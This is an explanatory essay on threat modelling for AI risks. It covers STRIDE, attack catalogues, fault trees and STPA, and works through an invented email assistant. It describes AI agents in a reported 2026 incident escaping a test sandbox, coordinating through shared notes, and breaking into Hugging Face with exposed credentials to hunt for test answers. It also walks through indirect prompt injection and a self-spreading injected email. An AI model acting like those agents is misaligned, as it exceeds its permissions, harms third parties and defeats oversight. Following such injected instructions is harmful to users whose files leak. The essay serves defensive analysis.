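# Threat modelling for unprecedented AI risks, and shared catalogues of attack techniques

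## What a threat model is and how one is made

A threat model is a structured account of what someone wants to protect, what could harm it, by what route, and what would prevent the harm. The practice comes from computer security, where engineers have made threat models of software since at least the late 1990s, preferably at the design stage, when flaws are easy to correct. People who work on artificial intelligence have since adopted the practice, some to keep attackers from abusing products already on sale and others to think systematically about harms that no AI system has yet caused.

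Security teams also maintain shared catalogues of attack techniques, vulnerabilities, incidents or risks, with common names, so that a defender at one company can learn from a break-in at another. The best-known catalogue of attacks on AI systems is ATLAS, from the American non-profit MITRE. It is modelled on MITRE's older ATT&CK, which covers techniques used against computer systems in general. These catalogues are based mostly on past attacks, but some of the AI risks that worry people most have never occurred, so threat models for those risks have to be based on something else.

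### The basic terms

The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists some twenty official definitions of *threat*. Most describe a circumstance or event that could do harm, but one equates a threat with the likelihood of harm. *The Threats To Our Products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999), an early threat-modelling paper written for colleagues at Microsoft, gives clearer definitions. A *threat* is anything that could happen, "malicious or otherwise", with an undesirable effect on the system. A *vulnerability* is the feature of the system that makes the threat possible, and an *attack* is what an intruder does to exploit that feature. Burglary is a threat, an unlocked back door is a vulnerability, and walking in through it is an attack. NIST's entry for *vulnerability* covers weak procedures as well as weak code, so a receptionist's habit of holding the door for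 strangers is also a vulnerability.

NIST defines *risk* as a function of how bad an event would be and how likely it is. To turn a list of threats into a risk assessment, someone therefore has to judge how likely each threat is, usually by looking at how often it has happened before.

An attacker's *capability* is what the attacker can reach and alter. NIST (2025), in a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, distinguishes four capabilities against generative AI: control of some of the training data, control of the model's parameters, query access (the ability to put questions to the model), and resource control (the ability to change documents or web pages that the model will read while it works). If a system reads email, anyone who knows the address has resource control.

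A *trust boundary* is the line between the parts of a system that its designers trust and the parts they don't. Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, four Microsoft engineers, call it perhaps the most subjective thing on the diagram in their 2006 article *Threat Modeling*, because trust depends on the job, and few people who trust their dentist would let him service their car. Analysts pay most attention to where data cross the boundary.

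Catalogues need a finer vocabulary for attacks, which MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* on ATT&CK illustrate with one example. The *tactic* is the attacker's aim at one stage, here to get passwords and other credentials. The *technique* is the general method, here dumping the credentials from wherever the operating system keeps them. A *sub-technique* is more specific and names the place, here a Windows store called the LSA Secrets. A *procedure* is one concrete use of the method, such as using the scripting tool PowerShell to inject code into a particular Windows process and read the credentials from the machine's memory. In ATT&CK, MITRE uses "procedure" only for what people have observed in real attacks.

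### The four questions

The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, written by fifteen practitioners, summarises the work in four questions. Adam Shostack, one of the fifteen, developed the wording between 2006 and 2014. His *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (2024) explains the choice of nearly every word.

A team answers "What are we working on?" with a picture of the system. Many teams draw a data flow diagram, though Shostack accepts anything that helps people agree on what they are looking at. He prefers "working on" to "building" because a team can still change what it is working on, while what it is building includes plenty of finished code that would take a lot of work to change.

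Shostack worded the question "What can go wrong?" plainly so that engineers and executives could answer it together without first agreeing on what a threat is.

The question "What are we going to do about it?" allows more answers than "How do we fix it?" would. A team can reduce a risk, remove it, accept it or pass it to someone else. Sometimes the answer is to drop a feature. Shostack imagines a company that decides not to collect pictures of customers' identity documents at sign-up, because it would never use them again and would have to keep them safe.

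The people who wrote the fourth question disagree about its wording. The Manifesto's version is "Did we do a good enough job?", which suits organisations that are just starting. Shostack's own version uses "good" because he finds "good enough" hard to assess and thinks it draws attention away from the long run. Neither version includes a standard for judging the work, and Hernan and colleagues admitted in 2006 that the field had no well-established way to measure the quality of a threat model. Researchers have since compared methods, but a team still can't tell from its finished model what it has missed.

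### STRIDE

Of the four questions, teams need the most help with "What can go wrong?" Kohnfelder and Garg published a paper on it in an internal Microsoft journal on 1 April 1999. *20 Years of STRIDE*, by Shostack + Associates, describes it as the first paper to structure the search for threats. Experts at the time, including Shostack, tended to think hard about a system and then share their results, which didn't help product teams that had no expert. Kohnfelder and Garg gave these teams six categories of threat to check their own designs against, and the categories' initials spell STRIDE.

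| Category | What happens | Property that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone passes for another user or machine | Authentication |
| Tampering | Someone changes data without the right to do so | Integrity |
| Repudiation | Someone does something and can later deny it, for want of proof | Non-repudiation |
| Information disclosure | Someone reads what they have no right to see | Confidentiality |
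| Denial of service | Someone makes the system unusable for others | Availability |
| Elevation of privilege | Someone gains more rights than the system should give them | Authorization |

The right-hand column comes from Hernan and colleagues. It is useful in practice because once an analyst has put a threat in a category, they know which property to defend and often a standard way to defend it, such as encryption for confidentiality.

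Microsoft's engineers later matched the categories to the parts of the diagram. Shostack (2008) calls this method "STRIDE per element" in *Experiences Threat Modeling At Microsoft*. The diagram has four kinds of part: processes (running programs), data stores, data flows, and interactors, which are the people and outside systems at the edges. All six threats apply to processes. Tampering, information disclosure and denial of service apply to stores and flows, and spoofing and repudiation apply to interactors. The method replaces an open-ended question with a finite list, which helps explain why Shostack describes it as usable by non-experts.

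### An email assistant

Take an invented product, an AI assistant for an employee of some company. It reads her mail, searches the company's files and sends messages on her behalf. It is an *agent*, an AI system that takes actions through tools over many steps. The data move like this:

1. Outside correspondents send mail to the employee's mailbox.
2. The mailbox passes each message to a program, the assistant proper.
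3. The employee types requests to the program.
4. The program shows her its answers.
5. When it needs a document, the program sends a search query to the company's file store.
6. The file store returns the matching files.
7. The program joins the developer's standing instructions, the employee's request, the mail and the files into one long text, the prompt, and sends it to a language model.
8. The model returns text, which is either an answer for the employee or a request to use a tool, such as "search files" or "send message".
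9. If the model has asked to send a message, the program sends it to the correspondents.

That makes two interactors (the employee and the correspondents), two processes (the program and the model), two stores and nine flows. STRIDE per element gives 4 questions for the interactors, 12 for the processes, 6 for the stores and 27 for the flows. All 49 can be answered in a long afternoon.

Three trust boundaries are fairly obvious. One separates the company from its correspondents, and mail crosses it in both directions. Another separates the employee from the file store, which holds files she isn't allowed to read. If an outside vendor runs the model, a third separates the company from the vendor. Such choices are a matter of judgement, and reviewers disagree about them. When the security firm Trail of Bits threat-modelled Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, the reviewer in Shostack + Associates'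 *Appsec roundup* (2026) liked much of the work but would have drawn external web servers as external entities. The equivalent mistake here would be to leave the correspondents off the diagram and treat the mailbox as the source of the mail.

Applying the STRIDE categories to the file store, the analyst comes to information disclosure and asks who can read what. If the program searches under its own account, which can open every file in the company, an employee who asks for "the pay review" gets everyone's salary. Kohnfelder and Garg described this mistake in 1999: a server that fails to act with the user's own rights gives the user access to everything the server can open. The remedy, which is just as old, is for the program to search with only the employee's permissions. STRIDE works here as its inventors intended, because the analyst moves from an element of the system to a threat category,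 then to the security property at risk, and then to a fix.

It works much less well on the next case. A stranger writes to the employee about an invoice, and the message includes a sentence telling the assistant to search the files for the word "merger" and send whatever it finds to the stranger's address. When the employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the program puts the message into the prompt. The model treats the sentence as an instruction and returns two tool requests, which the program carries out. This is *prompt injection*, an attack in which a model follows instructions in text it was supposed to treat as data. NIST calls this form indirect because the attacker plants the text in something the model will read. In the direct form, the attacker is the user.

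Most of the categories in the table do not fit this attack. The stranger wrote from a real address, so there was no spoofing. Nobody altered the message on its way, so there was no tampering in the usual sense. The program can log both actions and the service stayed up, so repudiation and denial of service do not apply either. Information disclosure did occur, but as the outcome, and the label doesn't identify the cause. Elevation of privilege fits best, since a stranger's words acquired the employee's authority, and Kohnfelder and Garg list a similar attack under that heading, in which untrusted data runs as code inside a trusted process. An alert analyst could therefore find the right category, but it is hard to turn into a fix. The table pairs elevation of privilege with authorization, and the assistant is fully authorized to search files and send mail, because the employee needs it to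 do both. The boundary that failed is inside the prompt, between the employee's sentence and the stranger's, and a data flow diagram shows the prompt as a single arrow.

Hernan and colleagues wrote that they could not show that a system will resist a threat whenever each of its components does. They thought that many threats appear only when components are combined.

### What changes when the system contains a language model

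NIST traces many of the security weaknesses of language-model applications to the fact that data and instructions share one channel. It compares this to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from what the user typed. But an opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine argues that a similar cure for prompt injection is unlikely, because the attack exploits the model's ability to act on ordinary language, which is what people want from it, and that defenders can therefore offer only statistical assurance. Stronger defences may yet come, but NIST advises treating the model as an untrusted component and designing the application around it, which suggests that it does not expect a fix soon.

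An AI system may refuse a prompt in one run and send a file in response to the same prompt in the next, so passing a test once proves little. Because outputs vary in this way, Microsoft's guidance on threat modelling for AI, *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, advises against the traditional practice of multiplying impact by likelihood when a system operates at very large scale, where something that happens once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day. It advises teams to rank threats by impact and use likelihood to choose the kind of response, with human review for rare and severe failures and automated controls for frequent ones.

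This argument is weaker than the advice it supports. At two billion interactions a day, a one-in-a-million event happens 2,000 times a day, and multiplication still gives the right answer if it uses the daily number of events rather than the rate per interaction. Hernan and colleagues gave a better reason to distrust small likelihoods in their 2006 article. They observed that a flaw with a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing by accident can look negligible until an attacker sets up the exact conditions that trigger it.

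An engineer can read an ordinary program and see what it will do with a given input, but a language model's behaviour is learned from enormous amounts of text rather than specified. Training gives the model a range of capabilities and tendencies, some of which, as NIST notes, its developers did not want. Microsoft points out that models perform unevenly across languages and dialects, and that these gaps matter even when nobody means harm. The email assistant might understand "please don't forward this" in English but misread it in a language that was scarce in its training data, and so forward the message without any attacker being involved. Kohnfelder and Garg described something similar as "trust abuse", in which software from a trusted source violates the user's privacy, on purpose or not. They put it outside their six categories, among threats that software alone could not fully address.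 It is hard to treat that case as secondary when a model has learned its behaviour.

Microsoft's advice for such systems is to start with assets instead of attacks, including intangible assets such as users' trust and the integrity of the agent's actions. The team then maps the system as it actually runs. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling*, a shorter companion page, lists what the map should include: how the program constructs prompts, what memory it can read, which tools it can call, which outside data it takes in, and where a human must approve. Both documents place many failures at the connections between components, and the longer one treats prompt assembly as a security boundary in its own right. The email assistant's diagram is missing that boundary. The team should also decide what the system must never do.

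For the assistant, one such rule might be that it never sends a file to an address the employee has not approved. The program, rather than the model, would enforce the rule. The stranger's sentence could still fool the model, but the file would not be sent unless the employee approved the address. Microsoft calls this limiting the blast radius. It acknowledges on the companion page that such controls add complexity, slow responses, and require people to approve actions. Microsoft offers no measurements of how well the controls work.

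It also overstates the break with the past by claiming in its guidance that "traditional threat modeling assumes that risks can be 100% mitigated". Microsoft's own engineers wrote in 2006 that they could not prove a design secure, and told readers to repeat the analysis until they were comfortable with the threats that remained. The difference now is in how much risk remains.

### Two ways to answer "What can go wrong?"

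An analyst can reason from the system's design, as with the 49 questions above, or go through a catalogue of known attacks and check whether each one would work on the system. *AI Risk Assessment via Threat Modelling*, a blog post of January 2026, recommends doing both, first drawing the system and going through it with a method such as STRIDE, then searching libraries of attacks on AI such as ATLAS.

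A catalogue of known attacks is useful because people forget things. Hernan and colleagues work through an imaginary system that collects sales figures from a company's sales staff. They draw the diagram, apply STRIDE to the flows, stores and processes, and then turn to a published list of questions based on known kinds of attack. One question is whether the system can tell a fresh message from a repeated one. It can't, or at least nobody had checked, so a salesman competing for a trip to Hawaii could submit the same sales twice. The attack was simple and already known, but nobody had thought of it. Hernan and colleagues report that such lists have, in a number of cases, kept teams at Microsoft from overlooking known attacks.

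The email assistant example illustrates the same point. STRIDE led to a rather unhelpful label for the stranger's message, whereas a catalogue with an entry on prompt injection would have led straight to the attack. But nobody could list prompt injection until somebody had noticed it. Before then, an analyst would have found no entry in a catalogue, but could still have used a diagram to ask what happens when a stranger's words and the employee's arrive in the same text.

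Reasoning from the design also has limits. The six categories summarise what had gone wrong with computers by 1999, and a learned system has no complete design to reason from. Microsoft (2026) describes AI's risks as novel and "without decades of hardened best practices", so an analyst has less experience to draw on than one who works on databases or networks. Even so, a catalogue has no entry for a harm that has never happened, and the analyst has to start from what the system can read, what it can do and whom it can affect.

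## What it means for an AI risk to have no precedent

A precedent is a past event similar enough to the feared one to inform an estimate of it. *Characteristics of Increasingly General-Purpose AI Risk*, written by the developers of one method for assessing AI risk, states that these risks "enter territory for which no precedent yet exists". This claim is hard to check as it stands, because an event can resemble past events in some respects and differ in others. At least five aspects of a risk can be new, and each deprives the analyst of a different kind of information.

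| What is new | An example with the email assistant | What the analyst lacks |
|---|---|---|
| The technique | A stranger gives the assistant orders in the text of a message | Defences that have proved themselves |
| The target | The attacker goes after a language model rather than a mail server | Knowledge of where the weak points are |
| The actor | The assistant itself decides to forward files, with no attacker involved | An idea of the motive, and of how often anyone would try |
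| The combination of steps | Reading mail, searching files and sending messages are each harmless, but together they leak a document | Any warning from checks on the separate parts |
| The scale of the consequence | The assistant leaks files at every company that uses it, all in the same hour | Loss figures from past cases, and perhaps the chance to recover |

Few risks are new in all five respects. Two hard cases show how much depends on which ones are.

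### Prompt injection and its false precedent

David C (2025), a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls the comparison between prompt injection and SQL injection dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. Security engineers new to prompt injection tend to think it is the SQL injection they already know, and he has noticed many colleagues with web security experience making the comparison.

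David C grants that prompt injection and SQL injection look alike, since in both a system treats an attacker's data as an instruction. But a database engine already handles data and instructions differently, so parameterised queries only have to enforce that distinction. A language model has no such distinction, because it only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far. Developers can label part of the prompt as data, train the model to give some text priority, or scan for suspicious phrases. These measures make attacks harder, but David C sees them as attempts to impose a distinction on a technology that doesn't have one. He too doubts that prompt injection will ever be fully fixed.

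David C suggests a better precedent than SQL injection, the *confused deputy*, which is a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. Engineers can fix the classical version, whereas he calls language models "inherently confusable". Even so, a team that has SQL injection in mind looks for a patch, while one that has the confused deputy in mind asks what a stranger could do with the assistant's tools and restricts them accordingly. David C likes a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges drop to that person's.

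Under this rule, the email assistant could not search the company's files while a stranger's message was in its prompt, so the stranger's request for files on the merger would fail even if the model tried to carry it out. The assistant also couldn't look up a figure to answer a customer, which may be a major reason for buying it. David C accepts that limitation, and writes that a language model may be a poor fit for a system whose security can't tolerate the remaining risk.

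The technique is therefore new in the way that matters most for defence, and so is the target. The actor can be an ordinary fraudster, and companies have long lost confidential files. Past leaks are a reasonable guide to how much damage an attack through the assistant would do, but not to how to stop one.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. It had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could really do, and ran them as agents in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The models got out of that environment, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for solutions to the test.

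Most of what the agents did there was what human intruders have long done. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), they used login credentials that people had left exposed online, exploited software flaws, and moved from one system to others. OpenAI writes that such agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions", and that the old fundamentals, such as giving each program as few rights as possible, matter as much as ever. The agents ran code on dozens of servers and copied four private code repositories. That damage is serious for the company, but well within what human intruders can do.

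The Hugging Face intrusion involved a new kind of attacker. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before anyone knew whose agents were responsible, says the intrusion differed from earlier ones "in one important way": an autonomous system had run it from end to end. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) called it one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack. OpenAI claims more narrowly that it was "the first known case of an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization". The qualifications matter because AI agents had already done much of the hacking, under human direction, in GTG-1002, an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025.

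A security team normally plans for attackers such as thieves, spies and angry former employees. Hugging Face had little reason to consider a model trying to score well on a test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed among themselves. The intrusion did not improve the agents' scores. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of them already had the answer they needed but carried on because they wrongly expected the grader to check how they had found it.

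*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) distinguishes two meanings of "threat modelling". In cybersecurity, the term refers to threats to a system, while people who work on advanced AI sometimes use it for threats that the AI system poses to society. The case of OpenAI's agents involves both, because the agents were the system under test and also the attacker.

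The combination of steps was partly new. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but they found a way to leave each other notes in a shared software service, and a discovery in one test run became the starting point for other runs. OpenAI concludes that agents can assemble attack routes that "may not be apparent when individual weaknesses are assessed separately". Hernan and colleagues had warned in 2006 that some threats appear only when components are combined, although they were not thinking of attackers who would combine them at machine speed.

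There had been warning signs even about the new kind of actor, the AI agent. On 8 May an agent with an impossible task tried to get internet access through the same software service, and by 26 May others had succeeded. That day agents in an unrelated workload used exposed Hugging Face credentials to create a repository on the site. On 27 June a monitoring alert led staff to the ExploitGym runs, but those on call advised that there was no need to stop them. On 5 July responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline and fixed the problems they had found. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents had internet access again.

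OpenAI has found no evidence that the use of Hugging Face credentials in May was connected to the July break-in. That hardly matters to an analyst, because one event can inform an estimate of another without having caused it. By the end of May, there was already a usable precedent at the same company for agents using someone else's credentials to gain access they shouldn't have.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The account of May and June rests largely on OpenAI's own investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI asked the two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to look only at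 7 to 13 July.

Nor was the break-in unforeseen. Hugging Face wrote that it matched the "agentic attacker" scenario that the industry had been forecasting.

### No record, so no assessment?

People who doubt that anyone can assess an unprecedented risk tend to argue roughly as follows:

1. An estimate of likelihood needs a record of comparable events.
2. For this risk there is no such record.
3. Therefore nobody can assess the risk.

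Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, make a similar argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), but their conclusion is weaker than line 3. They object to governments relying on people's estimates of the probability of human extinction, and they concede that by the time there is concrete evidence it may be too late. The stronger argument is still common enough to be worth examining.

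Line 1 is false as it stands. Narayanan and Kapoor give a counterexample themselves in a later essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. They got that figure by measuring its path and working out where it might go, not by counting how often similar asteroids had hit, and they kept measuring until they had settled the question. Nuclear engineers use another method, described by Ziosi and colleagues. They trace an accident back to its possible causes and forward to its possible outcomes, so they can study the steps even when the whole accident has never happened.

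AI is a harder case than either. No theory predicts how agents behave nearly as well as existing theory predicts how asteroids move. Analysts have records for some of the steps but not for others. Ziosi and colleagues note that where data are sparse or absent, analysts may need to ask experts for their judgement, a practice whose limits for advanced AI remain underexplored. So a weaker version of line 1 survives, which is that an estimate needs a record of similar events, a tested theory of the mechanism, or records of the parts, and for some AI risks there is little of any of these.

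Line 2 depends on the *comparison class*, the set of past cases that the analyst treats as the same kind of thing. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, estimated the chance that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, will cause human extinction by 2070. His estimates ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on which classes he used and how he interpreted and combined them, and his averages ran from about 0.03% to 4%. He sees this as a non-speculative case for concern, but adds that most of the classes don't support a probability of doom above 50%. The top of his range is more than 1,600 times the bottom, and most of that difference must come from decisions about what AI resembles.

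The usual problem is having too many candidate precedents. An analyst at Hugging Face in June 2026 who wanted to estimate the likelihood of a break-in of this kind would have found a long record of intrusions with leaked credentials, a handful of attacks carried out by AI agents, and no publicly known attacks in which the agents acted without human direction. The break-in that soon followed fit all three classes.

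An analyst would do better to use different classes of past cases for different questions. From the long record of intrusions she can learn how intruders get in and which defences slow them down, but not how often agents under test will look for answers on other people's servers. For that she needs OpenAI's logs from May, which she can't see. Whether an analyst has a precedent to use therefore depends partly on what other companies disclose.

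Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nuclear power is the right comparison for accidents with civilian AI. People often compare AI to nuclear weapons, which countries raced to build. Countries did not race to build unsafe reactors, because the harm from an accident fell close to home and the public turned against the technology. This is a good argument, but it depends on the harm staying local. In July 2026 OpenAI ran the test but another company suffered the break-in, and that company could have been in another country.

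Even if both premises hold for some risk, line 3 doesn't follow, because likelihood is only part of an assessment. An analyst can still work out how the harm would happen, how bad it would be and what would block it. She can also look for precautions that make sense over a wide range of likelihoods. For example, the rule that the email assistant never sends a file to an unapproved address is worth having whether one stranger in a hundred tries the attack or one in a million, as long as the approvals don't burden the employee too much. But without a likelihood she can't easily rank a remote catastrophe against a common nuisance, or decide how much money to spend on it. For those decisions, Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about unreliable numbers is a serious objection.

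### When nothing has happened yet

The opposite mistake is to treat an absence of events as evidence of safety. SQL injection is a poor guide to fixing prompt injection, but its history shows why this is wrong. David C recalls that security researchers first described it in the 1990s but that attacks peaked only around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL databases and few had protected them. The quiet early years came before there was much to attack, so they were not evidence that the flaw was harmless. David C fears that prompt injection will follow the same pattern as companies build language models into most of their applications.

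A lack of recorded incidents can also mean that nobody has looked for them. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face by 13 July, but OpenAI did not connect them to the break-in until 20 July. During that week, anyone at OpenAI counting such intrusions would have found none. Similarly, one internal team had seen agents exchanging notes and reaching the internet in May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was.

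Statisticians can put an upper limit on the rate of an event that has never occurred, but only while the thing they are counting stays the same. OpenAI found that out-of-bounds probing of its infrastructure became more frequent during a single training run. A clean record for last year's model, or even for an earlier version of this year's, may therefore be weak evidence about how the current one will behave. Tests have the same weakness, since a model that fails to do something dangerous in a few weeks of testing may still manage it later. *Characteristics of Increasingly General-Purpose AI Risk* therefore describes empirical evidence as a lower bound on what models can do.

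The absence of incidents is still evidence against a risk if the same model has had thousands of opportunities to cause one, under monitoring that would have caught it. Anyone who refuses to count that evidence has made their fear impossible to disprove.

### Is AI a normal technology?

Narayanan and Kapoor think that people exaggerate how new AI is, though they do not think it unimportant. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, summarises their position as treating AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, the car and the internet. On this view, much of what looks unprecedented has a long history. For example, steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies cut corners on safety to beat their rivals until regulators made them bear the cost.

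Narayanan and Kapoor's treatment of misuse is the most useful part for a threat modeller. A criminal might use AI for phishing by having it scan social media, pick out likely victims and write them convincing messages. None of these tasks is malicious in itself, and a model can't distinguish a thief's request for a persuasive email from a marketer's. Only the attacker's own code connects the steps. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences should be downstream of the model, in email filters, browsers and staff training, where security teams have decades of practice against human attackers. On this argument, a new combination of steps is still a familiar problem. The Hugging Face case partly supports this, since most of the remedies OpenAI lists would have made sense to a security engineer twenty years ago.

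The case fits much less well with what they say about misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against the intent of its developer or user. They expect organisations to catch such behaviour early, because a system has to perform reliably in less critical settings before anyone trusts it with important decisions. In their example, a robot sent to get paperclips "as quickly as possible" tries to steal them, and its owners immediately shut it down and redesign it. The model mainly responsible for the July break-in was a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and it did its damage during a test, which was supposed to be the less critical setting. OpenAI did not shut it down until 25 July, about four weeks after the on-call staff had let the tests continue.

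Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a *speculative risk*, meaning that we don't know whether the true risk is zero and further research might tell us. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disputes six of their theses, including the claim that one can set such risks apart and then give them low priority. The critics have the stronger argument on this point. Narayanan and Kapoor's own example of a speculative risk is the asteroid YR4, and astronomers responded to it by taking more measurements. If research can settle whether a risk is real, there is reason to do it soon, particularly when the harm might be permanent.

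The critics' other theses are harder to judge from the record. They deny that AI will necessarily spread slowly and that its progress has strict speed limits, and they consider superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) a real possibility. Narayanan and Kapoor's precedents come from technologies that people operated and that took decades to spread. Those precedents will remain useful if AI continues in that way, but if systems become far more capable than the people overseeing them, the comparison with electricity will stop being informative at some point, and nobody can say in advance exactly when.

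The disagreement matters most for the scale of the consequence. Ziosi and colleagues note that the lack of relevant historical data makes it harder to estimate the risk that people lose control of AI. For a permanent loss of control, no such data could exist before the event. Analysts can still watch for the smaller events that would probably come first, and some have now happened, such as agents getting around the controls on a test.

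## Building scenarios for harms that have not happened

Before an analyst can watch for the smaller events that would precede a disaster, she has to work out what they would be. She does this with a *scenario*, a causal chain from a *hazard* (a source of danger) to a harm. The whole chain may never have happened, but, as with a nuclear accident, she can still study its links, because people have often seen something like one of them and can test others in a laboratory.

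An analyst first defines the harm precisely enough that people could agree on whether it had happened. She then works backwards, asking at each step what would have to be true just before. She also works forwards from each hazard, asking what it could lead to, because working backwards finds only the routes to the harm she started with. Finally, she marks where a barrier, such as an automatic check or a required human approval, could break the chain.

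Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, define *risk modelling* as combining scenario building with estimates of how likely and how severe each scenario is. In their view, AI developers mostly do part of the estimating. Companies publish scores for what their models can do, but a high score on a hacking test doesn't show who would use the model, against whom, or with what result. Touzet and colleagues think such scores should feed into a risk model but can't replace one.

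### A fault tree for a message that spreads

A *fault tree* is the standard way to work backwards. The analyst writes the unwanted event at the top and its causes underneath, joining the causes with AND if all are necessary and with OR if any one is enough. An *attack tree* is the same diagram with an attacker's goal at the top.

Suppose the stranger who writes to the email assistant wants more than one company's files. His message tells the assistant to pass the message on, so that the assistants at other firms read it and pass it on in turn. For one assistant to hand the message to the next, all of these have to be true:

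- A: The message gets into the prompt, either because the employee asks for a summary of her mail (A1) or because the program later retrieves it as background for some other task (A2).
- B: The model follows the instruction.
- C: The model puts a copy of the message into outgoing mail.
- D: The mail leaves the firm, either because the program sends it without asking (D1) or because the employee approves it without noticing (D2).
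- E: The recipient has an assistant that reads incoming mail.

The top event therefore occurs when (A1 or A2) and B and C and (D1 or D2) and E all hold. This gives four *minimal cut sets*, the smallest combinations of events that are enough to cause the top event. Each contains B, C and E, plus either A1 or A2 and either D1 or D2. If the firm makes the employee approve every message, D1 can't happen, which eliminates two of the four cut sets. The other two remain possible as long as she sometimes approves messages without reading them.

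B, C and E are in every set, so a barrier that reliably stopped any one of them would close all four routes. The firm can't control E, and David C doubts anyone will ever fully fix B, which leaves C. The program could compare outgoing mail with what strangers have sent and block anything that repeats their text to a third party. This would also stop the assistant from forwarding ordinary mail, which is one of the things people want it to do.

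The earlier rule, that the assistant never sends a file to an address the employee has not approved, does not help here, because the message is not a file and the recipients may well be people she writes to every week. A barrier that works against one top event can be useless against another, which is a good reason to draw more than one tree.

An *event tree* works forward from the arrival of the message. It branches on whether the model follows the message, whether the copy then leaves the firm, and whether the next assistant follows it too. Depending on the branch, the outcome is an ignored email, one odd message to a customer, or a chain of infected firms. If the next assistant follows the message, the sequence starts again, which the fault tree doesn't show because it covers a single hand-over. The message spreads only if each assistant passes it, on average, to more than one other that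 also obeys it. Analysts often combine both trees in one drawing, a *bow-tie*, with causes on the left of a central event, consequences on the right, and barriers marked on both sides.

Researchers made such a message work in a study known as Morris II. They built test mailboxes from 2,000 messages belonging to 20 employees of Enron, the failed energy company, and inserted a self-copying prompt. In one configuration, about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant. At that rate, an assistant would have to send more than five to infect more than one other, assuming the recipients' assistants were just as weak. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes Morris II as proof of feasibility and "not an uncontrolled worm observed on public email systems". *AgentWorm* (2026) presents Morris II as a toy case and reports a self-spreading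 attack between agents on OpenClaw, a platform with real users. Both attacks were research demonstrations, and neither is evidence that such a message has spread among real companies.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, decided against fault trees, event trees and bow-ties because these trace an accident to the failure of individual parts and assume a clear triggering event. The first criticism is a little too strong. An analyst can put any event in a tree, and most of the events listed above are normal behaviour by the assistant and its users, but the method doesn't prompt her to think of them. The second criticism is fair. Unlike the spreading message, an employee gradually ceasing to read what she approves has no obvious trigger.

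### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which came out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts from a different idea of what an accident is. Somebody or something is supposed to keep a system within safe limits, and an accident happens when the system leaves them, whether or not any part has broken. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, point out that an AI may run exactly as its developers trained it and still create a hazard. The method has four steps:

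1. The analyst lists the *losses*, which are outcomes that people with a stake in the system won't accept, and the hazards, which in STPA are states of the system that could lead to a loss. For the email assistant, one loss is harm to a customer from the firm's own mail. The matching hazard is an assistant that can send mail while a stranger's text is in its prompt.
2. She draws the *control structure*, a diagram of who gives orders to whom and what information comes back. The employee gives orders to the program, the program decides which of the model's tool requests to carry out, and the employee sees a list of what it has sent.
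3. She goes through each order, or *control action*, and asks how it could be unsafe.
4. For each *unsafe control action* she writes *loss scenarios*, which explain how it could come about.

The third step makes the method systematic by checking each action for the failures listed in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025): the action may be absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, too long or cut short. For example, when the action is sending a message, the program might send something it shouldn't because the text came from a stranger, or fail to send a warning that the employee approved. It might also send her reply before she has finished correcting it, or keep sending after she has told it to stop.

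Her order to stop needs the same check, because the fault tree doesn't account for a correct order that comes too late. If she notices something odd and stops the assistant an hour after the hostile message arrived, copies are already in other firms' mailboxes and she can't recall them.

All this takes a lot of work. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) gives the example of a small system with 5 components and 20 control actions, which can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios.

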